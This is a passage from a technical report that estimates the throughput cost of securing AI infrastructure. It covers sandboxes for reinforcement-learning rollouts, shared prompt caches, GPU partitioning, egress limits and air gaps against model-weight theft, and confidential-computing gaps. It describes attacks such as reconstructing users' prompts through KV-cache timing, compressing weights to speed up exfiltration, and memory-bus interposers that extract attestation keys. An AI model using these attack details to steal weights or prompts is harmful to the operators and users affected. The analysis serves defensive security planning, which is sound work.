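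The GPUs don't have to lose that much throughput, because they can work on other rollouts while one rollout runs a command. The operator needs enough processors and memory to keep more rollouts in progress. In agent products, GPUs can likewise process other users' requests while a command runs.

Neither Amazon nor DeepSeek reports how the type of sandbox affects training throughput. Amazon uses containers with a shared kernel. Yan and colleagues explain that microVMs would need either whole physical servers or virtual machines inside virtual machines, and that gVisor only partly supports the packet filter they use to block outgoing traffic. They do not claim that their containers would stop a malicious neighbour. DeepSeek uses containers for most programming tasks and Firecracker for security-sensitive ones. It also runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so code that escapes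 from a container still doesn't reach the physical host.

### Most of the start-up time is downloading

A sandbox needs an image, a bundle of the operating system files, libraries and code for its task. If the server doesn't already have the image, it has to download and unpack it. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparing a sandbox with three common Python packages took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. At Amazon, the median start-up time was also 17.4 seconds when the server had to download the image, and 4.1 seconds when it did not. The choice between a container and a microVM changes these times by only a second or two.

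Sandboxes with GPUs can take much longer to start. *Firepool* (2026) reports that eight-GPU jobs at LinkedIn took 1.7 to 7.5 minutes on average to start when the server had to download the image. If the scheduler reserves the GPUs during a five-minute start-up and the job then runs for an hour, about 8% of the reserved GPU time is lost.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) also found that the choice of environment makes less difference as the task grows. It compared a single container, a hosted sandbox, containers managed by Kubernetes and a full cloud virtual machine. For a trivial command, the slowest environment took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. For a task that included copying a code repository and running tests, the gap between the cloud virtual machine and the hosted sandbox shrank to a factor of 1.9.

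For a rollout of 150 actions, the fastest option took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5 seconds, excluding the model's own time. Over a million rollouts, the difference adds up to about 5,300 hours of sandbox server time, not GPU time. The researchers work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

### When sandbox start-up leaves GPUs idle

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, measured a case in which start-up did hold up training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with 32 H800 GPUs, the version of the H100 sold in China. The average step took 366 seconds:

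- 54% went on generating text.
- 23% went on updating the model.
- 15% went on starting the sandboxes.
- The rest went on other overhead.

This was synchronous training, in which the system finishes a whole batch of rollouts before it updates the weights. If the GPUs do nothing else while the sandboxes start, the loss follows directly:

- start-up time per step, 0.15 × 366 = 55 seconds
- GPU time lost per step, 32 × 55 seconds = 29 minutes
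- length of a step without the wait, 366 − 55 = 311 seconds
- throughput loss, 55 / 366 = 15%

Some sandboxes also failed to start in time. Steps with such failures took 513 seconds on average, and the researchers saw them about once in every ten steps in production. At that rate, the average step time would rise to 381 seconds and the throughput loss to 18%.

Most of this loss would occur with any sandbox. Gao and colleagues used containers, and they attribute the longest delays to many servers downloading images at once and to overloaded disks and processors. In Moore and Zenla's test, Firecracker took 1.85 seconds longer to start than Docker. If all the sandboxes in a step start in parallel, that adds 0.5% to the 366 seconds. Stronger isolation would therefore delay this training job much less than slow downloads do.

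Very large batches of sandboxes do not start fully in parallel. When Yan and colleagues requested 10,000 at once, half were usable after 116 seconds and all after 308 seconds, even though the servers already had the images. The shared services that approve requests and assign network addresses limited how quickly the sandboxes could start.

### Hiding the start-up time

Asynchronous training removes much of the wait for sandboxes. The system updates the model with finished rollouts while others continue, so one slow sandbox no longer stops everything. With asynchronous training at Amazon, waiting for rollout sandboxes took at most 0.9% of the time per training step, and waiting for grading sandboxes took 4.5 to 6.8%. Running the tests took 8 to 11% with a single set of tests.

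**Pools** are sets of sandboxes that the operator starts in advance. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a pool cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds and its share of the training step to 1–2%. But the idle sandboxes raised reserved processor time to 2.46 times its former level. Sandboxes in Amazon's production runs cost an estimated 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, so the same increase there would add 2.5–5.8% of the GPU cost, which could cancel out the benefit. In three paired training runs, steps with the pool were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, but the uncertainty ranged from 38 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. Amazon still creates sandboxes on demand by default.

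A pool can also reuse sandboxes, which weakens the isolation between one job and the next. Amazon checks files, installed packages and running processes before it reuses a grading sandbox. With one set of tasks, 8 of 64,199 checks led to a new sandbox, but with another, 23.7% did. The checks cover only the places where the researchers had seen changes, so other changes could carry over into the next job.

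**Snapshots** store the memory of a sandbox that has already started and loaded its libraries. The server restores a copy for each new job, so jobs start quickly without sharing a used sandbox. Sivaraman and colleagues restored sandboxes with large Python packages in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, compared with 1.0 to 7.3 seconds to load the same packages from disk. Their measurements fit a simple formula:

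restore time = 0.32 seconds + 0.0031 seconds × size in megabytes

A 32 MB snapshot takes 0.42 seconds and a 1,000 MB snapshot takes 3.4 seconds, so one snapshot with every possible library would be slow. Building a set of small snapshots for common combinations of libraries made start-up 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods with the same storage.

Snapshots also make microVMs competitive with containers. Yan and colleagues tested CubeSandbox, a microVM system from Tencent. It restored a small sandbox in 0.08 seconds, while the container systems took 1.45 to 2.46 seconds to create somewhat larger ones. But CubeSandbox was less reliable under load and delivered at most 8,943 of 9,843 sandboxes in a large burst. The researchers warn that they may not have set it up well.

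**On-demand loading** starts a sandbox before its whole image has arrived and loads data only when a program needs it. DeepSeek found that programs read only 4 to 13% of the data in their images. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten servers, on-demand loading reduced the total time from more than 60 minutes to about 35, as fast as when all the images were already on the servers.

Some designs save time by isolating less. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaces containers with simpler Linux features that separate files and processes. This took 25% of the preparation time and about 5% of the storage that containers needed, but the programs still share the host's kernel.

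### How many sandboxes fit on a server?

Memory often limits the number of sandboxes more than processing power does, but a simple container needs little of it. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured about 50 MB per container when idle and 200 MB at peak, so 512 containers used only 5% of a GPU server's memory.

MicroVMs need more resources than containers because each has its own kernel and memory. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. The containers and microVMs do different work, so the fourfold gap doesn't measure isolation overhead alone. Part of the gap comes from wasted memory, because the host and the microVM can each store a copy of the same file and a microVM doesn't automatically return memory it no longer needs.

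DeepSeek lowered peak memory use by 40% by letting microVMs share the host's copy of a file, although peak processor use rose from 27% to 41%. It also lowered average memory use by 21% by returning unused memory.

These densities depend on overcommitment, in which the operator promises sandboxes more memory and processor time than the server has. This works because most sandboxes use little of their share. Amazon instead reserves the full amount for each sandbox. A sample of its sandboxes used 10.5% of their reserved processor time and 1.9% of their reserved memory. An operator who reserves this much could probably switch to microVMs without losing much density, since the extra memory microVMs need would fit inside the reservation.

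### How shared prompt caches leak information

Many requests to an inference server start with the same text, such as a company's instructions to the model. The server can keep the KV cache for this shared prefix and skip that part of prefill next time. By default, serving engines share these caches among all customers.

Customers can observe the time saved by caching. If the first token arrives unusually fast, someone has probably already sent a prompt with the same beginning. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), a cached prompt on an A100 GPU with vLLM 0.26.0 needed only about 22% of the usual time to first token. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks that used this difference to reconstruct other users' prompts. Two of them had reported success rates of 89 to 99% and needed roughly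 110 to 310 requests per token. Confidential mode does not prevent such attacks, because the attacker needs only the service's ordinary interface.

Delaying the fast answers would hide the difference but remove most of the benefit of caching for users. Separating the caches is more direct. *Governing the KV Cache* explains that vLLM and SGLang look up cached text by its tokens alone. If the engine adds the customer's identity to the lookup, customers can reuse only their own text. The lookup takes hardly any longer, so the lost throughput comes from computing the same prefix again for each customer.

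### What separate caches cost

The throughput lost depends on how much text different customers have in common, which Chu and colleagues measured for three data sets. The table shows the estimated effect on throughput, assuming that their figures are shares of all prompt tokens and that prefill takes 30% of GPU time when everyone shares one cache.

| Data set | Reused from the same user | Reused from other users | Extra prefill with separate caches | Estimated throughput loss |
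|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiturn Chat | 31% | 9% | 16% | 5% |
| ShareGPT | 7% | 25% | 38% | 10% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63% | 171% | 34% |

For ShareGPT, for example, 67% of the tokens must be computed with a shared cache and 93% with separate caches, which is 38% more tokens. Prefill therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.30 × 1.38 = 0.41 of the original total time, which increases the total from 1 to 1.11.

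Chu and colleagues also found that separate caches increased the time to first token by 2 to 9% for Llama 2 13B and by 8 to 39% for Llama 2 70B. In long conversations, the increase was 50% for Qwen3-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1. The increase is greater for larger models because each recomputed token takes more arithmetic.

An operator can limit the throughput loss by isolating whole companies from each other instead of isolating each employee. Colleagues can then reuse the same instructions and documents, but they could also detect each other's prompts.

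### Sharing only harmless text

The simplest compromise is to share the service's fixed instructions across users and keep each user's text separate. Chu and colleagues describe this as a common practice. It works well when the instructions are long and identical for everyone.

Their own system, SafeKV, tries to share more. It treats all new text as private and then checks it in the background, so the checks don't delay the answer:

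1. Fixed rules look for obvious personal data, such as email addresses and phone numbers. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds.
2. A small language model checks for less obvious cases, which takes around 120 milliseconds.
3. The main model checks the uncertain cases, fewer than 8% of requests.
4. If the text passes, other customers can reuse its cache.
5. The system keeps counting how many customers use each piece of text and how often. If a few customers request it again and again, which may be a sign of an attack, the system makes it private again.

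In long conversations, SafeKV reduced the added time to first token from 50% to 12% for Qwen3-235B and from 118% to 34% for DeepSeek-R1. Separate caches produced 26 to 62% fewer tokens per second than SafeKV.

These losses are probably larger than most operators would see, because the researchers used H20 GPUs. According to Gao and colleagues, an H20 has only 15% of the computing speed of an H800 but slightly more memory bandwidth. Prefill depends on computing speed, so it takes up a much larger share of the total time on an H20, and skipping it saves more.

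SafeKV also protects less than separate caches. On average, attackers still detected cached private text in just under 6% of the periods tested. The small model's accuracy fell from about 97% on simple prompts to roughly 50% on long ones whose meaning depended on context. Operators with medical or legal customers may prefer to keep all caches separate and accept the performance loss.

### GPUs that stand idle because of fixed group sizes

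Operators can also give each customer separate GPUs, but this can leave GPUs idle because no one else may use them.

The problem is worst for Hopper GPUs in confidential mode, which operators can assign only individually or as a whole server of eight. With B300 servers, operators can also assign GPUs in groups of two or four. The table shows the share of assigned GPUs that the customer does not need.

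| GPUs needed | Assigned on Hopper | Idle | Assigned on B300 | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 63% | 4 | 25% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 8 | 38% | 8 | 38% |
| 6 | 8 | 25% | 8 | 25% |
| 8 | 8 | 0% | 8 | 0% |

Three customers who each need two connected GPUs would take up three Hopper servers, or 24 GPUs, but only six GPUs of one B300 server. On Hopper, 75% of the capacity would sit idle, a much larger loss than confidential mode itself causes on a busy server. A customer with enough traffic can avoid this waste by running four copies of a two-GPU model to fill its server.

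Joining several single-GPU virtual machines is not a practical way around the limit. When Yin and Wang disabled NVLink on the B300 server, the GPUs exchanged data at about 10 MB/s, a tiny fraction of NVLink's speed.

If the operator places customers badly, a B300 server can still have enough free GPUs for a new customer but be unable to group them. Yin and Wang counted only two possible groups of four GPUs, so each must be one fixed half of the server. If two customers with one GPU each are in different halves, six GPUs are free but neither half is available as a group of four. Placing both in the same half avoids this. Setting up or removing a group takes 10 to 20 seconds, which matters little for customers who stay for hours.

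Some jobs need less than one GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU into isolated parts, each reserved for one job. DeepSeek uses it to test the speed of GPU programs, since several tests can run at once without interfering with one another. It compiles the programs on ordinary processors first, so that no part of a GPU sits idle during compilation. For jobs where exact timing doesn't matter, DeepSeek lets several containers share a GPU without dividing it, which wastes less capacity but isolates the jobs less.

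## What do network isolation and limits on outgoing data cost?

Network isolation restricts what a whole cluster can send and receive, whereas a sandbox confines one program. Filters and limits on outgoing data probably take little GPU time from a training cluster, because it sends out little data. A busy public service sends so much text that a limit low enough to stop a thief could also hold back customers' answers. Full disconnection mostly slows down staff, but it could also prevent a company from training one model at several sites.

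Operators can isolate a network to different degrees:

- **Segmentation** divides the network into parts and allows only approved traffic between them. An intruder who breaks into a storage server, for example, can't easily move on to the management servers.
- **Egress limits** leave the connection open but cap the rate at which data can leave.
- **Disconnection**, also called an air gap, removes every network link to the outside. Staff bring in data and software on disks or other physical media.

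### Filtering traffic inside a cluster

A network filter checks each packet against a list of permitted senders, receivers and services, and drops any packet that doesn't match. Operators can run the filter on the server, in a switch or in a data processing unit (DPU).

Filtering software on the server takes CPU time, which reduces throughput only if the GPUs have to wait for the CPU. A larger problem is that RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel, so an ordinary software filter cannot inspect it. Based on the speeds in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, sending the traffic through the kernel would make a transfer take 1.72 times as long. If a training job spends 20% of each step waiting for the network, this change alone would reduce its throughput by about 13%.

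A switch already reads each packet's header to decide where to send it. Its hardware can check the header against filtering rules at the same time, so filtering by address need not slow the traffic. But a switch has room for only a limited number of rules, and it usually can't identify which program on a server sent a packet.

A DPU sits between the server and the network, so it can also filter RDMA traffic. It can keep enforcing its rules even if an intruder controls the server's operating system. SecurityWeek's *Enhancing Data Center Security Without Sacrificing Performance* claims that DPUs provide this security "without any negative performance impact". An executive at the security company Armis wrote the article, which contains no measurements.

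Lawo and colleagues tested encryption on DPUs and found that the cards fell short of full speed only with small packets. This is indirect evidence about filtering, which also takes some work for each packet and so might have little effect on the large packets that carry most training traffic.

Inspecting the contents of packets takes much more work than checking addresses. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that ordinary monitoring methods may not be feasible at the speeds of AI clusters. It also argues that segmentation and inspection are less useful in training clusters because so much of the traffic stays inside the cluster.

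Operators can avoid most of this work by filtering only at the edges of a training cluster. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, each GPU sends about 35 GB of gradients per step, or 36 TB in total. A batch of 4 million tokens is about 16 MB, so a filter between storage and the GPUs would handle less than a millionth as much data. Checkpoints are larger than batches but much less frequent. Filters between the training servers would do little to protect the weights in this example, since every server holds a complete copy of the model.

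### How an egress limit slows a thief

An egress limit works because the weights of a large model are far bigger than most of the data that a protected cluster needs to send out. The minimum time for a theft over the network is:

time = size of the weights in bits / permitted bits per second

Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 100 Mbit/s takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The table gives the transfer times for two sizes of model.

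| Outgoing rate | 1 TB of weights | 5 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s (one fast network card) | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 46 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 463 days |

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that such limits are relatively simple to enforce. If separate hardware enforces the limit, an attacker who controls every server behind it still cannot send data any faster.

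A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first, an attack that Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) study in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. If the thief shrinks the weights to a quarter of their size, a 93-day transfer takes about 23 days. The limit only delays the theft, so the company still needs a way to detect it and cut the connection.

### Why limits suit training better than public services

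A training cluster takes in a lot of data but sends out mostly logs, measurements and test results. An egress limit applies only to outgoing traffic, so training data can still arrive at full speed. A limit of 1 Mbit/s allows about 10.8 GB per day, or 11 MB for each of 1,000 researchers. That is enough for logs and charts, and the limit would not slow the GPUs. The finished model needs another route to the inference servers, such as encrypted disks or an approved exception to the limit.

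A public service cannot set its limit on outgoing data below the amount of text its customers need. If it produces a million tokens per second at four bytes each, it must allow 4 MB per second, or 32 Mbit/s. A thief who could use that whole allowance could copy a 1 TB model in about 2.9 days.

Large services may send even more. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text per day and that a leading model is about 1 TB. An egress limit that allowed this much output would delay a thief by about a day. A commenter on the post suggests 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB of weights. With those ranges, a theft at the full output rate would take between 2.4 hours and 10 days.

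Redwood Research predicted that a model's total output over its lifetime would be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. If a service steadily sends out 1,000 times the size of its model over one year, a thief using the full allowance could copy the model out in a thousandth of a year, or about 9 hours.

A thief who used the full allowance would block customers' answers, and the operator would soon notice. Using only the spare capacity that the operator keeps for busy periods would be less conspicuous. If the service normally sends 32 Mbit/s and the limit is 48 Mbit/s, the spare 16 Mbit/s would carry 1 TB in 5.8 days. A tighter limit leaves less spare capacity for a thief but makes customers wait when demand rises.

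An egress limit does not reduce throughput until the service reaches it, and then it caps the output. If the operator of the million-token service set a limit of 16 Mbit/s, the service could deliver only half its tokens, and adding GPUs would not help. A service sending images would reach the limit much sooner, since a 1 MB image uses as much of the allowance as 250,000 tokens.

Operators can free up bandwidth by compressing the text they send, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the protected network. If reasoning makes up three-quarters of the tokens, removing it would reduce the traffic from 32 to 8 Mbit/s. The GPUs would do the same amount of work, because they would still generate the reasoning.

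A false alarm also does less damage in a training cluster than in a public inference service. If the security team blocks all outgoing traffic for an hour, the cluster can keep training and send its logs later, but the service can't return any answers.

### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data for the systems that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new controls. The system can block traffic when it detects unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it was very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before being detected.

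Setting the limits also forced Anthropic's staff to find out which data was leaving their systems, and this knowledge helped them detect and respond to attacks. The company described the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary to protect model weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic still listed limits on outgoing data and network segmentation among its main protections for "multi-terabyte model weights". Both also appear in its August risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is. The public version of the risk report omits the caveats on six of the ten listed controls, so outsiders cannot tell how well the limits work. None of these accounts gives the permitted data rate or the effect on throughput.

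Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. This restricts where data can go. An egress limit complements the block by capping how much data can leave, even if a thief finds an approved destination.

### What changes when a cluster is disconnected?

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would place all development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Hardware would limit how much data can leave each enclave, though the draft does not yet set a rate.

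Data from outside goes through several steps:

1. Staff put it in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
2. Automated tools search it for harmful content, such as poisoned training examples.
3. People review all or some of the data that the tools flag.
4. Only data that passes can move to the internal network.

Physical media can carry training data into an isolated cluster quickly enough. A text dataset of 15 trillion tokens is about 60 TB at four bytes per token. If staff can copy it from disks at 2 GB per second, the transfer takes a little over 8 hours, a short delay before a training run of several months. Screening the data could take much longer, especially if people have to read part of it.

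A disconnected cluster is poorly suited to work that needs fresh outside data. Guo and Tomlinson point out that AI services often retrieve documents from company databases while answering, and that agents exchange data with external systems. A disconnected cluster would need local copies, which become outdated between deliveries. A public service also needs a connection to its customers.

Software updates also take longer, because developers must test and sign all code before it can run in a weight enclave and may not use interactive coding tools there. Thiergart and colleagues limit the delay by allowing faster experiments elsewhere on the disconnected network. An AI model can write and run experimental code there without full human review, as long as the code stays in a confined environment and has no direct access to the weights.

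### Could a company still train across several sites?

Companies spread training over several data centres because one site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. They warn that attackers could intercept the traffic on such long-distance links.

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each weight enclave within one facility and banning direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above the egress limit would have to use encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under these rules.

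The difficulty is that gradients contain one number for each weight. If both use the same number format, a full set of gradients is as large as the model itself, so any limit that delays a thief delays each exchange of gradients just as long. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one set takes up 140 GB:

| Method | Time to send one set of gradients |
|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s link | 2.8 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s limit | 3.1 hours |
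| 1 Mbit/s limit | 13 days |

Without protection, each training step took 2.7 seconds on 1,024 GPUs with 4 million tokens per step. Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, so the draft's rules would make ordinary training across several sites impractical.

Training might still be possible if sites exchange data only rarely. Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning in which couriers carry gradients between sites once a day, but they call the idea speculative. At 2.7 seconds per step, each site would complete about 32,000 steps between deliveries, and the copies of the model could drift far apart. This may be less of a problem for reinforcement learning than for ordinary pretraining, because a step that includes long programming tasks can take several minutes. At 366 seconds per step, as in the training job that Gao and colleagues measured, each site would complete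 only about 236 steps a day.

The draft leaves open whether several encryption devices in a row could make a long-distance link safe enough against a state attacker. If they could, the rule might be relaxed. Otherwise, a company with two equal sites could use only half its GPUs for any one ordinary training run. The other site could work on something else, so the company would train its largest model more slowly but would not lose half its total output.

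### Machine time and staff time

Isolation can waste staff time even when the GPUs are fully used. Suppose a researcher spends 5 minutes changing a program and 10 minutes testing it, which allows 32 attempts in an eight-hour day. If further testing and code signing add an hour to each attempt, the researcher can make only six. The GPUs can run other jobs in the meantime, so measured throughput would not fall.

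Physical security adds to the work. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two authorised people to be present in areas with access to protected information, so a two-hour repair by one technician would take at least four hours of staff time. They would also ban wireless devices and video calls in these areas.

If a software fault stops a large training run, the GPUs may sit idle until staff have tested and signed a fix. An extra six idle hours each month would reduce throughput by about 0.8%.

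These are estimates, and neither Thiergart and colleagues nor Guo and Tomlinson measured the effect of isolation on machines or staff. Anthropic has published some staffing figures, but they cover security in general, not just isolation. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. In a company-wide effort that began in April 2026, it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features.

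Most teams had finished this work by early summer. If the 150 engineers each spent two months on it, the work took 25 person-years. Blocking outgoing traffic was one of many changes they made, so it probably took much less time than that.

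## What is left unprotected to keep costs low, and would new hardware change that?

Confidential mode is fast partly because chip makers left out some protections that would slow it down. It guards well against hostile software on the host, but much less well against someone who can attach equipment to the server. New hardware could speed up transfers and protect larger groups of GPUs, but neither TDISP nor NVIDIA's announced rack-wide mode would defend server memory against replayed data, the missing protection that would slow it down most.

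### GPU memory and NVLink

*CloakLM* (2026) and Yin and Wang both report that a firewall, not encryption, protects the memory of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, so the claim in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Blackwell encrypts its memory is probably wrong. *CloakLM* attributes the choice to speed. The GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, and encryption would slow every read.

The throughput saved by leaving GPU memory unencrypted is unknown, but it can be roughly estimated from NVLink. On Blackwell, confidential mode reduces NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 18%. If encryption reduced memory bandwidth by the same share, decode would lose nearly as much throughput, because it spends most of its time reading memory. That would exceed the total loss of 1 to 8% that companies measured with adapted engines and long answers.

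An attacker would have to open the GPU package to read this memory directly. Gu and colleagues point out that such probing is likely to destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes it. But the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require tamper protection wherever an AI chip holds unencrypted data.

Hopper's unencrypted NVLink traffic is easier to reach because it runs between packages. Blackwell closes this gap.

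### What server memory encryption leaves out

A confidential virtual machine keeps prompts, answers and encryption keys in the server's memory, which the processor encrypts. Encryption makes the data hard to read, but an attacker could still alter it, or save an old encrypted block and put it back later. In such a replay, the processor accepts the outdated data as current because the old block is genuine.

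Replay protection is cheap on a link, because the sender and receiver can each count the messages, as the CPU and GPU do over PCIe. Memory is harder to protect because every block needs its own count. The original version of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE for single programs, used a tree of counters:

1. Each block of memory has a counter. The processor raises it at every write and uses it in the encryption.
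2. The counters also lie in memory, where an attacker could replay them, so further counters protect them, level by level.
3. The top of the tree stays inside the processor, out of the attacker's reach.

The processor may have to fetch and check counters from several levels before it can trust a block of memory. Each extra level covers eight times as much memory (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*), so extending the protection from 128 MB, a typical limit for the original SGX, to 512 GB would take four more levels.

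In *SecScale*, Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) simulated the slowdown using a standard set of processor benchmarks. The tree alone reduced performance by 17% in a design with 128 MB of protected memory and by 34% in one with 512 GB. Their own design, which reads data first and verifies it later, was 10% faster than the 512 GB design but would still lose about 27% of performance. Programs that use memory heavily can lose more. Chhabra, Alameldeen and colleagues report that one of the best designs slowed such programs by a factor of 2.3 on average, a throughput loss of 57%.

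Intel dropped the integrity tree, and with it replay protection, when it brought SGX to large servers. According to Johnson and colleagues, this left only a small encryption delay on each memory access. Sunny and colleagues report that Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two technologies that NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on, also lack replay protection.

Intel (2026) sets out what its current server processors protect. Against attacks by software, it lists full protection from reading, alteration and replay, because access controls keep the host's programs away from the memory. Physical attacks are different:

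| Physical attack on memory | Original SGX | Current SGX and TDX, standard mode | Current SGX and TDX, cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Altering data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Replaying old data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The cryptographic integrity mode adds a short check value to each 64-byte block. Intel stores this value in space meant for error correction, so the mode needs no extra memory bandwidth but leaves less of that space for correcting memory errors.

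Asad and Grunseid state that the hardware in their test system detects replay attacks, but Intel's table supports this only for attacks by software. The losses of 1.5 to 3.6% they measured therefore do not include the overhead of protecting against physical replay attacks.

Restoring the tree might slow an AI server less than the benchmarks suggest, because it would slow the CPU and not the GPU. If a decode step takes the GPU 20 ms while the CPU spends 5 ms preparing the next step, a 34% loss of CPU performance would lengthen the preparation to 7.6 ms, and the GPU still wouldn't wait. If none of the work overlapped, the step would grow from 25 to 27.6 ms and throughput would fall by 9%. The loss could be larger where the GPU already waits for the CPU to encrypt data or launch kernels. Operators cannot test this, because the server TEEs that support NVIDIA's confidential mode do not offer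 such a tree.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers showed that the missing protections matter in practice. All three of these attacks use a device between the processor and its memory modules:

- **WireTap**, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded encrypted memory traffic. Intel's encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text every time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out what some of them were.
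- **Battering RAM**, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory accesses. This gave the researchers the ability to read and change memory that SGX should have protected.
- **TEE.fail**, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended WireTap from DDR4 memory to servers with the newer DDR5 memory.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000. The researchers used it to extract secret keys from machines with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

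A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single leaked prompt. The thief can produce a valid report for an unprotected machine, and customers who trust the report would release their data or weights to that machine. The researchers did not attack the GPU's own memory, but they showed that stolen keys could also defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode and let an attacker run AI workloads without any TEE protection.

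The makers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, and that it would not issue an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. It recommended the cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

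AMD likewise announces no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it gives the same answer to a related attack by a group that includes several of the Battering RAM researchers.

These exclusions conflict with NVIDIA's stated goals. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" and say that devices attached to PCIe or DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. But NVIDIA leaves protecting server memory to the CPU makers, and both exclude such attacks. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's goals could expect more protection than the whole system provides.

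The attacks require attaching a device to the memory, so they matter most to customers who distrust the people with access to the building. A cloud operator, a technician or a state might be able to attach one. An outside intruder or another customer cannot, so protection against those groups is no weaker. Intel advises customers to consider who physically controls a machine, and owners can demonstrate their control with the certificates they hold for it. In practice, locked rooms and trusted staff have to provide the protection that the memory encryption lacks.

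Some weaknesses are mistakes rather than choices made to save time. In 2026, researchers published Fabricked, a software attack that needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack gave a malicious host full access to virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and let the host forge attestation reports. It exploits flaws in how AMD's processors route memory traffic during start-up. Fixing such flaws need not slow normal operation.

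### Side channels

A side channel reveals information about data indirectly, through a program's behaviour, such as its timing or the memory addresses it uses. For instance, a tokenizer that looks up pieces of a prompt in a table may use addresses that depend on the prompt.

AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that lets a host trace memory accesses in Intel TDX virtual machines, down to a single 64-byte block. AMD considers the techniques known behaviour outside its threat model. Intel acknowledges that one of its protections can make a side channel more precise. TDX prevents the host from keeping a second copy of protected data in the processor's cache under another key, and an attacker can use that mechanism to learn which block a program is using.

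AMD leaves the remedy to programmers and recommends constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. Such code often does extra work, such as reading a whole table to hide which entry it needs. Confidential-mode benchmarks with ordinary serving software do not include this extra work.

### The switch software on B300 servers

On a B300 server, several customers can share the switches that connect the GPUs. The host runs the program that divides the switches among them, called Fabric Manager. Yin and Wang list what customers can and cannot check:

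| Customers can check | Customers cannot check |
|---|---|
| Their confidential virtual machine | Which version of Fabric Manager is running |
| The GPUs' confidential mode and attestation reports | Fabric Manager's configuration |
| The health and layout of their NVLink connections | The routing tables that decide where their traffic can go |

Blackwell encrypts NVLink, so misrouted traffic should expose encrypted data rather than readable weights. The host could still disrupt the traffic or observe its volume. A customer with a single GPU and no NVLink connection does not depend on this software.

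The gap exists because customers share the switches. On Hopper, one customer gets the whole server, which avoids the gap but can waste far more capacity than encryption does. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can check, and signing the routing tables. The virtual machine and the signatures could both be checked when a customer's job starts, so the checks should hardly affect throughput.

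### What TDISP would change

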